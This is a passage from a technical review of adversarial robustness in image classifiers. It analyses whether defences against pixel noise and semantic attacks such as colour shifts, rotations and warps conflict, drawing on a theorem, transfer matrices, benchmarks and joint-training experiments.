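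By Hölder's inequality, ⟨g, u⟩ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖u‖_p, so a gradient g that meets the margin must have ‖g‖_q ≥ C/‖u‖_p, and some gradient attains this bound. A colour-invariant gradient has zero inner product with every z in V, so ⟨g, u⟩ = ⟨g, u − z⟩. Applying the inequality to u − z, with z as close to u as possible, gives ‖g‖_q ≥ C/dist_p(u, V). This bound is strictly larger because dist_p(u, V) is smaller than ‖u‖_p.

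As an example, consider l_2 noise in two dimensions, and let V be the horizontal axis and C = 1. The table gives the smallest gradient norm for two choices of u.

| Colour sensitivity | Norm for u = (0.6, 0.8) | Norm for u = (0.96, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halved | 1.07 | 1.98 |
| Removed | 1.25 | 3.57 |

For u = (0.6, 0.8), the shortest gradient that achieves the margin is u itself, with a colour sensitivity of 0.6. If the gradient's horizontal part is removed, the whole margin must come from the vertical part of u, so the gradient's length must be 1/0.8 = 1.25. To first order, noise with a budget of 0.5 then does as much harm as noise with a budget of 0.625 did before. When u lies almost entirely in V, the part of u outside V is small, so the gradient must be much longer.

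The same numbers apply to a task with two pictures of opposite labels, at u and −u. A classifier that uses both coordinates tolerates l_2 noise up to 1, while one that uses only the vertical coordinate tolerates up to 0.8 for the first u and 0.28 for the second.

Xie and colleagues restrict p to values strictly between 1 and infinity, which excludes the l_infinity noise they use in their experiments. For l_infinity, the comparison of minimum norms still holds under their misalignment assumption, but that assumption is harder to satisfy. For u = (0.6, 0.8), the gradient with the smallest sum of absolute entries is (0, 1.25), whose colour entry is already zero. Requiring colour invariance therefore does not increase the minimum norm, even though the angle between u and V is unchanged.

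### Partial invariance and the size of the budgets

The theorem compares complete colour invariance with no restriction. Between these two cases, most of the increase in the gradient norm comes as colour sensitivity approaches zero. In the first example, a gradient with colour sensitivity s has a squared norm of at least 1 + (0.6 − s)²/0.64. Cutting s by a tenth, from 0.6 to 0.54, raises the minimum norm by only 0.3%.

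Training penalises colour sensitivity but does not require it to be zero, so the size of the reduction depends on the budgets. If the average recipe minimises the sum of the two first-order terms, ε‖g‖ + ηs, then a colour budget half as large as the noise budget gives a colour sensitivity of 0.25 and a gradient norm of 1.09. Once the colour budget reaches three quarters of the noise budget, the minimum is at complete invariance. The comparison in the theorem is therefore reasonable for large colour budgets but overstates the increase in gradient norm for small ones.

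Small colour budgets raise another problem. Xie and colleagues measure both budgets in the same l_p norm, so their linearised colour attack is a noise attack confined to V. If η ≤ ε, the noise attack can make every colour change that the colour attack can, so a network that resists the noise also resists the colour changes. This holds even if the first-order expansion is inaccurate. The worst-case recipe would then gain nothing by sacrificing noise robustness. In the example, it would start to sacrifice noise robustness only when the colour budget exceeded 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times the noise budget.

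Real colour attacks do exceed the noise budget, but the expansion is least reliable for such large changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate for changes of finite size. The first-order term dominated in their experiments, but they tested l_infinity noise of only 0.5% of the pixel range. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times that size. Laidlaw and Feizi's colour attack on red-green-blue values could move each one by 0.1, which is twenty times that size. *ColorFool* (2019) classes other colour attacks as unrestricted with respect to pixel intensity.

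Adversarial training makes the expansion more accurate. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) proves that the change in loss is at most |⟨g, δ⟩| + γ, where γ measures how far the loss departs from a straight line within the budget. Networks trained with stronger attacks had a smaller γ. But the bound covers only changes within that budget, and a colour change may go far outside it. V also only approximates the attack. For example, a hue shift moves each colour around a circle, while V contains only the tangent at the starting point.

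### Does noise robustness harm colour robustness?

Xie and colleagues describe the conflict as bidirectional. They argue that training against noise pushes the gradient towards the one with the smallest full norm, which still has some colour sensitivity. This does not mean that noise training makes colour sensitivity worse, because the restricted norm never exceeds the full norm, so reducing the full norm also caps colour sensitivity.

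Suppose an ordinary network has the gradient (3, 4), with a norm of 5 and a colour sensitivity of 3. Noise training that changes the gradient to (0.6, 0.8) cuts the colour sensitivity by 80%, to 0.6. Noise training has therefore helped against colour, although the network is still more sensitive than an ideal colour specialist, whose sensitivity is zero.

The guarantee does not hold in the other direction, because colour training restricts only the horizontal part of the gradient, so (3, 4) might become (0, 4) or (0, 40). The calculation therefore fits an asymmetry better than a symmetrical conflict, and the experiments show an asymmetry. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, training on l_infinity noise raised accuracy under a colour attack from 3.0% to 50.6%, while training on the colour attack raised accuracy under noise only from 0.0% to 5.7%. Wang and colleagues also found that l_p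 training helped against most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks reduced l_p robustness.

The calculation does not explain why Laidlaw and Feizi's network trained only on colour attacks scored 45.8% against them, less than the noise-trained network. The cap is also loose for large colour changes. Adding 0.2 to every pixel value is a change 22 times as large as the usual l_2 budget, so the cap allows it to raise the loss by up to 22 times as much as the noise.

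### A margin on the loss

The margin assumption is about the gradient of the loss, but the argument for it is about the classifier's output. The output has to change somewhere between a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, but the loss can be nearly flat at both pictures and change steeply between them. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient equals, up to sign, the gradient of the difference between the two class scores multiplied by the probability given to the wrong label. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the loss gradient is only a hundredth of the score gradient. Where the loss is flat, both sensitivities can be close to zero.

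*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) suggests that misclassified pictures are the most likely to satisfy the assumption. In an adversarially trained network, the norms of the loss gradients on unaltered pictures formed two distinct clusters, and the misclassified pictures were concentrated at large values. Raising the loss on these pictures increases the robust risk but doesn't reduce robust accuracy, because the network already gets them wrong. A higher loss matters more for correctly classified pictures near a decision boundary, but the theorem doesn't determine how many of these satisfy its assumptions.

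### Input gradients and parameter gradients

The theorem compares two possible input gradients at a fixed picture, so it does not show that the parameter gradients for noise and colour point in opposing directions during training.

A model whose two weights are themselves the input gradient illustrates the gap. At the weights (3, 4), the parameter gradient of the noise penalty ‖g‖ is (0.6, 0.8) and that of the colour penalty is (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, so a small enough step against either gradient reduces both penalties. The penalties conflict only once the margin constraint binds and confines the weights to the line 0.6g₁ + 0.8g₂ = 1, and then only between (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1.25). Elsewhere on the line, a single step along it can reduce both penalties.

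In a deep network, each weight also affects the input gradients at many pictures. Limited capacity could make the parameter gradients for two attacks conflict, even if the trade-off in the theorem did not occur at any single picture. Measuring parameter gradients therefore tests a different explanation of negative transfer.

*Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) draws a related distinction for defences that alter images to disrupt several image generators at once. It argues that methods for removing conflict between parameter gradients generally assume that the tasks are compatible somewhere in parameter space, and that applying them directly to pixels may produce only an inefficient compromise.

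The theorem applies to any differentiable classifier, however its parameters are arranged, so it does not show that the two objectives need decoupled optimisation, as Xie and colleagues conclude. Their network routes inputs to separate parameters. Away from a switching point, though, it sends a picture to the same part whether the tiny change is in noise or colour. That part has a single input gradient at the picture, so the minimum norms still apply. Separate parameters could still help against changes large enough for the router to tell apart, but the first-order analysis does not cover those.

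### What is special about colour

The proof does not require V to contain colour changes. Xie and colleagues write that the framework applies whenever perturbations within a subspace can model a threat, but they leave the formal extension to spatial and generative attacks for future work. A small rotation also has a direction, given by the rate at which each pixel changes as the picture begins to turn, and so does a smooth warp. Yet in Sun and colleagues' experiments, noise training tended to reduce resistance to rotations and increase resistance to warps, a difference the theorem alone cannot explain.

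Colour could be special because of how much of u lies in V. Xie and colleagues assume some alignment but do not measure it. Adding a separate constant to the red, green and blue values gives a V with three dimensions out of 3,072. On average, a random direction has about 0.1% of its squared length in such a subspace, and removing that part raises the minimum l_2 norm by about 0.05%. In the example with u = (0.6, 0.8), the share was 36% and the increase was 25%. A large increase therefore requires the classes to differ in colour far more than they would along a random direction.

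Laidlaw and Feizi provide an indirect check. Converting every CIFAR-10 picture to greyscale before classification makes a network insensitive to any change that leaves the grey values alone. This lowered the ordinary accuracy of an undefended network from 92.2% to 88.3%, so colour carries some useful information, but the network could do without most of it. For networks trained against the colour attack, greyscale conversion lowered accuracy under noise from 5.7% to 4.2%. The direction agrees with the theorem, but both figures are close to zero. A network could also ignore a uniform colour change without losing the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, which greyscale conversion removes.

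The theorem can apply even when colour isn't needed for ordinary accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) gives conditions under which a classifier can be robust to a set of transformations without losing ordinary accuracy. The main condition is that, once you know which family of transformed pictures an image belongs to, the particular version tells you nothing more about its label. The two pictures at u and −u satisfy this condition if the attacker can move them freely along V, because the vertical coordinate determines the label. A classifier that ignores the horizontal coordinate still classifies both correctly, but it tolerates less noise.

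Finally, the theorem compares the best possible gradients, and a trained network may be far from the best in either case. Singla and colleagues compared shift-invariant convolutional networks with fully connected ones on artificial data. When each class consisted of 50 random, mutually perpendicular vectors, the average l_2 change needed to fool the network was 0.033 for the convolutional network and 0.113 for the fully connected one. When the classes consisted of sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, the convolutional network was more robust, at 0.272 against 0.129. Shifting a wave gives a combination of the same sine and cosine, whereas shifting a random vector adds new directions to the class. The networks also differed in design, but the reversal shows that invariance can accompany better noise robustness on some data.

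## Experiments that train on one attack and test on others

A transfer test trains a network on only one attack and measures its robust accuracy against others. It shows whether learning one defence improves or damages another, but not what a network loses by learning both at once. The result depends heavily on the starting network. An ordinary network has almost no robustness to full-strength pixel noise, so training on a semantic attack can cause a large drop in that robustness only if the network already resists such noise.

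### Noise training and rotations

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared ordinary networks with l_infinity-trained ones. The attacks could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The strongest attack tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each picture. Of the two weaker attacks, one tried ten random combinations and the other followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shift.

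| Accuracy, % | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 |
| Shifts only, full grid | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 |
| Rotations only, full grid | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Both, full grid | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Both, ten random tries | 73.3 | 51.2 | 20.1 | 19.4 |
| Both, gradient steps | 79.8 | 81.2 | 62.7 | 33.2 |

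On MNIST, noise training cut accuracy against the full grid of shifts and rotations from 26.0% to 1.2%. The harm came from shifts, since accuracy against rotations alone rose slightly. On CIFAR-10, noise training lowered accuracy against shifts alone and against rotations alone, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Of the unaltered pictures that each network classified correctly, the ordinary network still got 71% right under shifts and 27% under rotations, and the noise-trained network got 74% and 26%. The CIFAR-10 decline therefore reflects the drop in ordinary accuracy that noise training usually causes, with no sign of further damage to spatial robustness. Engstrom and colleagues call the two kinds of robustness largely orthogonal, which fits the CIFAR-10 results better than the MNIST results.

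When the attacker searches by gradient steps (bottom row), the results reverse on both datasets. Noise training nearly halves spatial robustness on CIFAR-10 and slightly improves it on MNIST. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low local peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions, all places where gradient steps get stuck. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network looked robust at 62.7% only because the attack failed to find the rotations that fool it. A transfer result for rotations therefore means little unless the attacker searched almost exhaustively.

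### Transfer depends on the budget

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used five types of attack: l_infinity, l_2 and l_1 noise, elastic warps, and a JPEG attack that limits how much the numbers that encode a picture in JPEG compression can change. Each type had six or seven budgets, each double the one before, giving 32 attacks in total. They trained each network on a single type of attack for 90 epochs, so a low score against another type cannot result from forgetting an earlier defence.

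Training on warps with one of the three largest budgets generally raised accuracy against large warps but lowered it against all the other attacks. Kang and colleagues point out that they could not have detected this effect if they had used only one budget per attack. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that training on noise made networks more resistant to warps.

Training on l_2 noise instead of l_infinity noise slightly lowered accuracy against l_infinity noise but raised it against all other attacks, including warps. Experiments that use only l_infinity noise may therefore understate how well noise training transfers to semantic attacks.

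Budgets for different attacks have no common unit, so Kang and colleagues suggest choosing each attack's range by its effects. Training on the smallest budget should barely reduce ordinary accuracy, while the largest should greatly reduce accuracy or confuse people. When they deliberately chose uneven ranges, the l_1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. They also doubted that even 100 gradient steps found the worst warps, so the true accuracies against warps may be lower than reported.

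### Eleven attacks in turn

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed transfer matrix between l_p and semantic attacks by training an l_infinity-robust CIFAR-10 network on one attack at a time, in three-epoch runs. They adjusted most of the semantic budgets until the starting network scored between 20% and 60%, so that its score had room to rise or fall.

Wang and colleagues give results for three l_p attacks and eight semantic ones. Among the semantic attacks, Wood adds a wood-grain pattern, Gabor adds patches of stripes, and Pixel makes blocks of the picture coarser. In the table, each row is a training attack, each column is a test attack, and each entry is a change in percentage points.

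| Trained on | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 | Wood | Elastic | Pixel | Snow | Gabor | JPEG | Blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.5 | −3.2 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 1.3 | −17.3 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| l_2 | −10.5 | 4.1 | 14.2 | −0.6 | 12.7 | −4.3 | 1.4 | −8.3 | 11.7 | 7.9 | −8.5 |
| l_1 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 19.2 | 9.1 | 2.8 | −4.6 | 8.9 | −2.5 | −7.9 | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Wood | −21.2 | −29.8 | −30.1 | 9.7 | 20.5 | −15.1 | −3.3 | −9.1 | 14.9 | −34.6 | −20.8 |
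| Elastic | −5.2 | −3.0 | −8.1 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 15.2 | −2.5 | 12.3 | −23.3 | 7.6 | −9.6 |
| Pixel | −6.9 | −6.7 | −1.7 | −12.6 | 0.2 | −5.7 | −15.4 | 18.8 | −0.3 | −10.4 | −9.7 |
| Snow | −1.1 | −3.3 | 1.0 | −1.8 | −18.8 | −4.5 | 4.0 | −38.5 | 23.5 | −11.7 | 13.3 |
| Gabor | 26.1 | 21.0 | 14.3 | −16.6 | 21.3 | −2.8 | −13.2 | 12.3 | −18.3 | 29.7 | −2.7 |
| JPEG | −15.3 | −13.6 | −8.4 | −15.7 | −14.2 | −5.7 | −1.3 | 14.5 | −7.1 | −24.9 | −7.4 |
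| Blur | 8.9 | 5.9 | −1.8 | −4.7 | 10.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −6.4 | −20.1 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Fog | −8.8 | −7.5 | −1.1 | −6.8 | −16.3 | −1.2 | 13.5 | −1.8 | 15.7 | −9.8 | 2.6 |
| Sum | −24.5 | −16.7 | 1.6 | −21.2 | 17.4 | −26.0 | −1.7 | −7.4 | −28.5 | −30.3 | −20.5 |

Training on l_p noise raised 15 of the 24 semantic scores, and the average change across all 24 was a gain of 2.1 points. Training on semantic attacks lowered 18 of the 24 l_p scores, and the average change across all 24 was a loss of 4.0 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric. They also report a total of −0.355 for their matrix, in fractions rather than percentage points, but that sum covers only the first seven attacks, from l_infinity to Snow. The total for all eleven is −1.578.

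Training on one semantic attack also lowered robustness to the other seven by 3.3 points on average, nearly as much as it lowered l_p robustness. The losses are therefore not limited to transfer between semantic and l_p attacks.

### What the order of training does to the matrix

Wang and colleagues call the training sequential, and the reported accuracy changes make sense only if each run started from the network that the previous run produced. Wood training lowered l_1 accuracy by 30.1 points, which is impossible starting from the 7.7% that Croce and Hein measured for an l_infinity-trained network of this kind. If the runs were chained, the first three raised l_1 accuracy to about 45%, and Wood training then cut it to about 15%. Similarly, Gabor training added 26.1 points to l_infinity accuracy, which is unlikely starting from the original network's 48% or so. In a chain, the earlier runs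 had already reduced that accuracy to about 13%, and Gabor training raised it to only 39%.

The training order affects how the asymmetry should be interpreted. All three l_p runs came first, so none of them could erase semantic robustness that the network had just learned. The semantic runs began when l_p robustness was near its peak. The first of them, Wood, accounts for 81 of the 96 points that the l_p scores lost in total during semantic training. Without it, the average loss is only 0.7 points. Wood training may be unusually harmful, since it also reduced robustness to blur by 35 points, before the network had trained on blur. But only a second chain in a different order could separate the effect of the attack from the effect of its position.

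The column sums are therefore the net changes from the start of the chain to the end. After three epochs on each attack, the network was weaker against nine of the eleven than at the start. Much of this loss is probably forgetting. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues cycled through 21 attacks in a fixed order for ten epochs in total, so each attack got less than half an epoch on average. The weighted average of robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.2%. The two experiments used different sets of attacks, but frequent returns to each attack clearly prevent much of the damage that long separate runs cause.

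Some entries seem to reflect unstable training more than any relation between attacks. Training on Pixel lowered robustness to Pixel by 5.7 points, and training on JPEG lowered robustness to JPEG by 7.1. Elastic training improved elastic robustness by 1.8 points, while Wood and Gabor training each improved it by more than 20. Accuracy against JPEG rose or fell by over 15 points in six of the eleven runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that three epochs may be too few for the loss to become smooth. In their longer runs on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, accuracy remained unstable for about the first six epochs. The pattern of signs across many entries is therefore more reliable than any single entry.

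### Training on a perceptual budget

Some training transfers well to both kinds of attack. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel budget with a limit on how different two pictures look, as estimated by a neural network. The estimate is LPIPS, a distance that compares the network's internal responses to the two pictures. The calculation first rescales the responses at each position in each layer to length 1. It then divides each layer's responses by the square root of the number of positions and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is

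d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The attack searches for an image within a fixed distance of the original that the classifier mislabels. It raises the score of a wrong label relative to the right one, and subtracts a penalty when the distance exceeds the limit. If the penalty is too weak to enforce the limit, the attack increases it. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in the usual min-max loop. The classifier being trained can also serve as the network that measures the distance.

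Laidlaw and colleagues tested a perceptually trained network on 100 ImageNet classes with five attacks not used in its training: l_infinity noise, l_2 noise, smooth warps, recolouring and a JPEG attack. Its union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after l_2 training and 0.5% after l_infinity training. If the attacks were mutually exclusive in Tramèr and Boneh's sense, no training method could achieve much of this accuracy. The comparison does not rule out negative transfer, though, because a network trained on a single attack might still do much better on that attack.

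Training on the perceptual attack transfers partly because its threat model is broad and nearly contains the narrower ones. In tests of which images each attack could make a network misclassify, the perceptual attack succeeded on nearly all those where l_2 noise or warps did, and on some where they failed. This breadth also makes the perceptual threat model hard to defend against. The strongest perceptual attack reduced even the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy. Union accuracy over five attacks is weak evidence of robustness to other attacks.

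### A benchmark with 180 attacks

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) ran a much wider test. They evaluated 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack, including noise, warps, recolouring, JPEG and perceptual attacks, at 20 strengths each. For each of the 180 attacks, they also trained specialist ResNet-18 models and used their average robust accuracy as the baseline. A model's competitiveness ratio is its robust accuracy as a percentage of this baseline, so a model with 30% accuracy scores 50 where the specialists average 60%.

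A network trained on three kinds of l_p noise with additional data had the best average score, 67.8. A network trained only on l_2 noise, with a million synthetic images added, came second with 65.4. Without additional data, the network trained on three kinds of noise scored 63.5. Noise training therefore carries over to a wide range of attacks, and more data can provide most of the benefit of training on more kinds of noise.

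The worst-case scores, each the lowest ratio over all 180 attacks, were far lower. The best model scored 3.3. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, that model's accuracy on the attack with the lowest ratio was at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Perceptual training produced the two highest scores, 3.3 and 3.0, but those networks had only about 72% ordinary accuracy.

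Low scores on the benchmark are mostly evidence of a lack of transfer, not of negative transfer. None of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks, and the leading model had seen only 8.8% of them. A model trained on an attack has a large advantage over one that has never seen it, even if the two defences are fully compatible. The attacks that move pixels were the hardest. The best average score against elastic warps was 38.5, from a model trained on l_infinity noise.

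Dai and colleagues also found that longer perceptual training, whose threat model is meant to cover all imperceptible changes, generally raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. They traced the decline to worse performance against elastic warps, a semantic attack and the only attack type whose worst-case score did not rise over the epochs.

Larger networks did not transfer better. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally outscored the deeper ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and Dai and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit to the attacks they have seen. Joint training may still need a large network, since none of these networks had to learn several separate attacks at once. Extra synthetic data raised the average score to 69.1 but barely changed the worst case.

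Newer training methods have not clearly raised these averages. In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested their method on the benchmark with four network designs, and its average scores ranged from 51.9 to 61.9. With the same design as the 2023 leader and no extra data, their method scored 61.1, compared with the leader's 63.5.

### What the asymmetry implies

Noise training often helps against semantic attacks, and any account of negative transfer that predicts harm in both directions has to explain why. In Wang and colleagues' matrix, there are 24 pairs of one l_p attack and one semantic attack. Training on either attack harms robustness to the other in only 7 of them. In 4 pairs it helps in both directions, and in the remaining 13 it helps in one direction and harms in the other. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, noise and colour training each helped against the other attack, though by very different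 amounts.

This is consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's theorems, which limit how high two robust accuracies can be at the same time. An ordinary network starts near zero on both and can improve on both before it reaches any limit. Gains from a weak start are therefore evidence against the simpler claim that improving one defence always weakens the other, but not against a conflict among the best achievable models.

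Gradient conflict can be tested more strictly because its effect is symmetric to first order. Let g_A and g_B be the parameter gradients for two attacks at the same weights. A training step on A with learning rate s changes the loss on B by −s⟨g_A, g_B⟩, and a step on B changes the loss on A by the same amount. For the earlier example gradients, (4, 1) and (−1, 1), the inner product is −3, so at a learning rate of 0.1 each attack's step raises the other's loss by 0.3. Training on A therefore cannot help B while training on B harms A, as long as the steps are small and start from the same weights.

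Wang and colleagues' runs did not take small steps or start from the same weights. Three epochs of training can change the weights enough for curvature to matter, and equal changes in loss need not produce equal changes in accuracy. The 13 pairs with opposite signs therefore do not refute gradient conflict, but gradient conflict does not explain them. To test for gradient conflict, researchers would have to measure both gradients at the same weights.

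The input-gradient calculation suggests, more simply, that noise training also limits sensitivity to small colour changes, while colour training leaves sensitivity in most input directions unconstrained. An ordinary network has little noise robustness for colour training to destroy, but a noise-robust network can lose its robustness because nothing in colour training maintains it. This explanation accounts for both Laidlaw and Feizi's small gain and many of Wang and colleagues' losses without assuming that the two defences are incompatible.

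Forgetting does not explain every case. Noise training on MNIST destroyed the substantial robustness to shifts that an ordinary network has. Large-warp training lowered accuracy against all of Kang and colleagues' other attacks. Neither network had an earlier defence to forget, so these results are better evidence of a real conflict than the fine-tuning matrix, but both involve moving pixels, not changing colours. For colour attacks, forgetting is enough to explain the transfer results, and only training on both attacks throughout can rule it out.

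## Experiments that train on both kinds of attack at once

In the best-controlled experiments, a network trained on two attacks throughout training scores a few points lower against each attack than a network trained only on that attack. Reported losses are much larger in experiments with five or seven attacks, but they could have several causes besides a conflict between noise and semantic changes.

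### Noise with rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh compared models trained on one attack with models of the same architecture trained on both. One attack added l_infinity noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST and up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is twice as large. The other was their rotation-and-shift attack, which tried ten random combinations during training and the full grid during testing.

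On MNIST, the best joint model, trained with the worst-case recipe, reached 89.6% against noise and 85.6% against rotations, compared with 91.4% and 94.6% for the specialists. With 1,000 test pictures, the 1.8-point loss against noise could be due to chance, but the 9-point loss against rotations is too large to be. The noise specialist classified only 0.2% of pictures correctly under rotation, and the rotation specialist classified none correctly under noise.

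The table compares worst-case joint models with the best scores a single model could reach if joint training cost nothing.

| Accuracy, % | Average, specialists | Average, joint | Union, highest possible | Union, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noise and rotation | 93.0 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10, noise and rotation | 76.8 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10, l_infinity and l_1 noise | 68.6 | 64.1 | 66.2 | 61.1 |

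On CIFAR-10, training jointly on noise and rotations lowered average accuracy by 4.4 points, while training jointly on two kinds of noise lowered it by 4.5. The loss was therefore no larger when one of the attacks was semantic. This doesn't fit Xie and colleagues' view that negative transfer is particularly acute between l_p and semantic attacks, though their evidence comes mostly from colour attacks.

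The joint models tended to fail on the same pictures under both attacks. If the MNIST model's failures under noise and rotation had been independent, its union accuracy would have been about 77% instead of 83.8%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that the models classify most pictures correctly under either every attack or none, and that some pictures may be easier to classify robustly.

### Perfect accuracy on the training set

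Tramèr and Boneh's joint CIFAR-10 models reached 100% accuracy on the training set, and the shortfall appeared only on new images. This suggests a failure to generalise more than a failure to optimise, because some training images should have remained misclassified if conflicting parameter gradients had prevented training from meeting both objectives. The perfect training accuracy also makes it less likely that the network was too small to fit both attacks.

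Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the joint models memorised more because they failed to find features that resist both attacks. Such features may exist but take more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to learn. In that case more data should help, and extra data raised average scores in Dai and colleagues' benchmark. But if no such features exist, as in the toy task, more data would make no difference. Perfect training accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, since a large network could also memorise a training set drawn from the toy task.

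Gradient conflict could still contribute indirectly, by steering training towards weights that fit the training pictures but generalise badly.

### A loss that PGD did not reveal

The largest loss in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments occurred when they trained networks on MNIST against l_infinity, l_1 and l_2 noise together, with no semantic attack. These networks learned the thresholding that leaves PGD without a gradient. The table gives accuracy against l_2 noise under PGD alone and under the strongest of three attacks (one of which uses no gradients) for each image.

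| Accuracy against l_2 noise, % | PGD alone | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| l_2 specialist | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| l_infinity specialist | 78.1 | 11.3 |
| Joint, average recipe | 77.7 | 58.3 |
| Joint, worst-case recipe | 75.7 | 56.0 |

Under the stronger test, the joint models were 14 to 16 points less accurate than the l_2 specialist, although both beat it under PGD alone, which looks like positive transfer. Over all three kinds of noise, the better joint model averaged 63.4%, compared with 80.5% for the specialists. Masking is only part of the explanation, because PGD was enough to reveal a drop in accuracy against l_infinity noise, from 91.1% for the specialist to 76.7% and 71.7% for the joint models.

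Tramèr and Boneh found that the l_infinity specialist had a lower training loss against gradient-based l_1 and l_2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks. The training objective therefore favoured masking by thresholding, and the l_1 and l_2 specialists were robust only because their training had settled on a solution with a higher loss. To avoid masking, Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks or extending provable defences to several kinds of noise, but both require a lot of computation.

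Joint training takes a lot of computation, which encourages designers to use weaker attacks. *StyleAT* (2026), a training method for face recognition, combines weakened semantic attacks with PGD attacks of only a few steps, with settings chosen so that training finishes within a few days. Training on weak attacks can make masking easier to learn. Without a standard test for semantic attacks, masking could also hide a joint model's loss of robustness to them.

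### Smaller losses with a different training objective

Rowe and colleagues repeated the comparison of noise and rotations with a noise budget of about 8/255. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimises

L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output for picture x, and x′ is any picture that the attacker can make from x. The loss on the unaltered picture encourages correct answers, and the term with β penalises outputs that an attack can change. Rowe and colleagues tested noise with a strong adaptive version of AutoAttack and rotations with a grid of 300 combinations. The CIFAR-10 results below are for β = 6.

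| Trained on | No attack | Noise | Rotation | Union | Noise added after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 84.9 | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Rotation | 94.9 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The worse of the two for each picture | 84.7 | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
| Noise added after rotation | 82.8 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 83.7 | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

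The model trained on the worse of the two attacks trailed the specialists by 2.4 points against noise and 4.6 against rotations. Its union accuracy was 49.9%, only about 3 points below the best possible, 53.0%. On MNIST, the same method trailed them by 0.2 and 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 and 9.0 in Tramèr and Boneh's experiment. The networks and training objectives both differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of TRADES, but it does show that the loss on MNIST depends on more than the two attacks.

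Much of the rotation loss on CIFAR-10 probably occurs because noise training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The rotation specialist classified 94.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, while the joint model and the noise specialist both scored about 85%. Under rotation, the joint model kept 91% of its accuracy on unaltered pictures and the rotation specialist kept 86%, so the joint model's lower rotation accuracy came mainly from pictures it misclassified before any attack. This still counts as negative transfer, since adding noise training lowers rotation accuracy, but the cause need not be a conflict between the two kinds of invariance. On MNIST, both models classified more than 99% of unaltered pictures correctly, so this explanation cannot account for the loss there.

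### Training on pictures that carry both changes

Joint training can also apply both changes to the same picture. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, warped each picture smoothly and then added noise. Their warp could move each pixel by at most 0.3 of a pixel's width, about 1% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture. At each attack step, the algorithm updated the warp, recomputed the gradient and then updated the noise. They trained some networks with multi-step attacks and others with one-step attacks.

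| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, % | No attack | Noise | Warp | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise specialist, several steps | 85.7 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 11.6 |
| Warp specialist, several steps | 91.0 | 18.7 | 70.8 | 13.4 |
| Joint, several steps | 76.4 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 29.6 |
| Noise specialist, one step | 91.1 | 58.4 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| Warp specialist, one step | 94.1 | 35.8 | 65.7 | 30.5 |
| Joint, one step | 92.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 53.1 |

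With multi-step attacks, the joint model scored 5.5 points higher against noise than the model trained only on noise, but 10.6 points lower against warps than the model trained only on warps. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, joint networks lost more against noise, about 20 points, than against warps, where they lost only three or four. Neither kind of robustness suffers more in every case, though the two studies used different warps and budgets.

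The joint model's gain against noise may come from other differences in training rather than from the warps. Zhang and Wang trained the joint model for 300 epochs and the noise specialist for 100. They also trained the joint model with label smoothing, which replaces fully certain labels with less certain ones, and with attacks targeting a randomly chosen wrong label. The noise specialist followed Mądry and colleagues' recipe, which uses neither.

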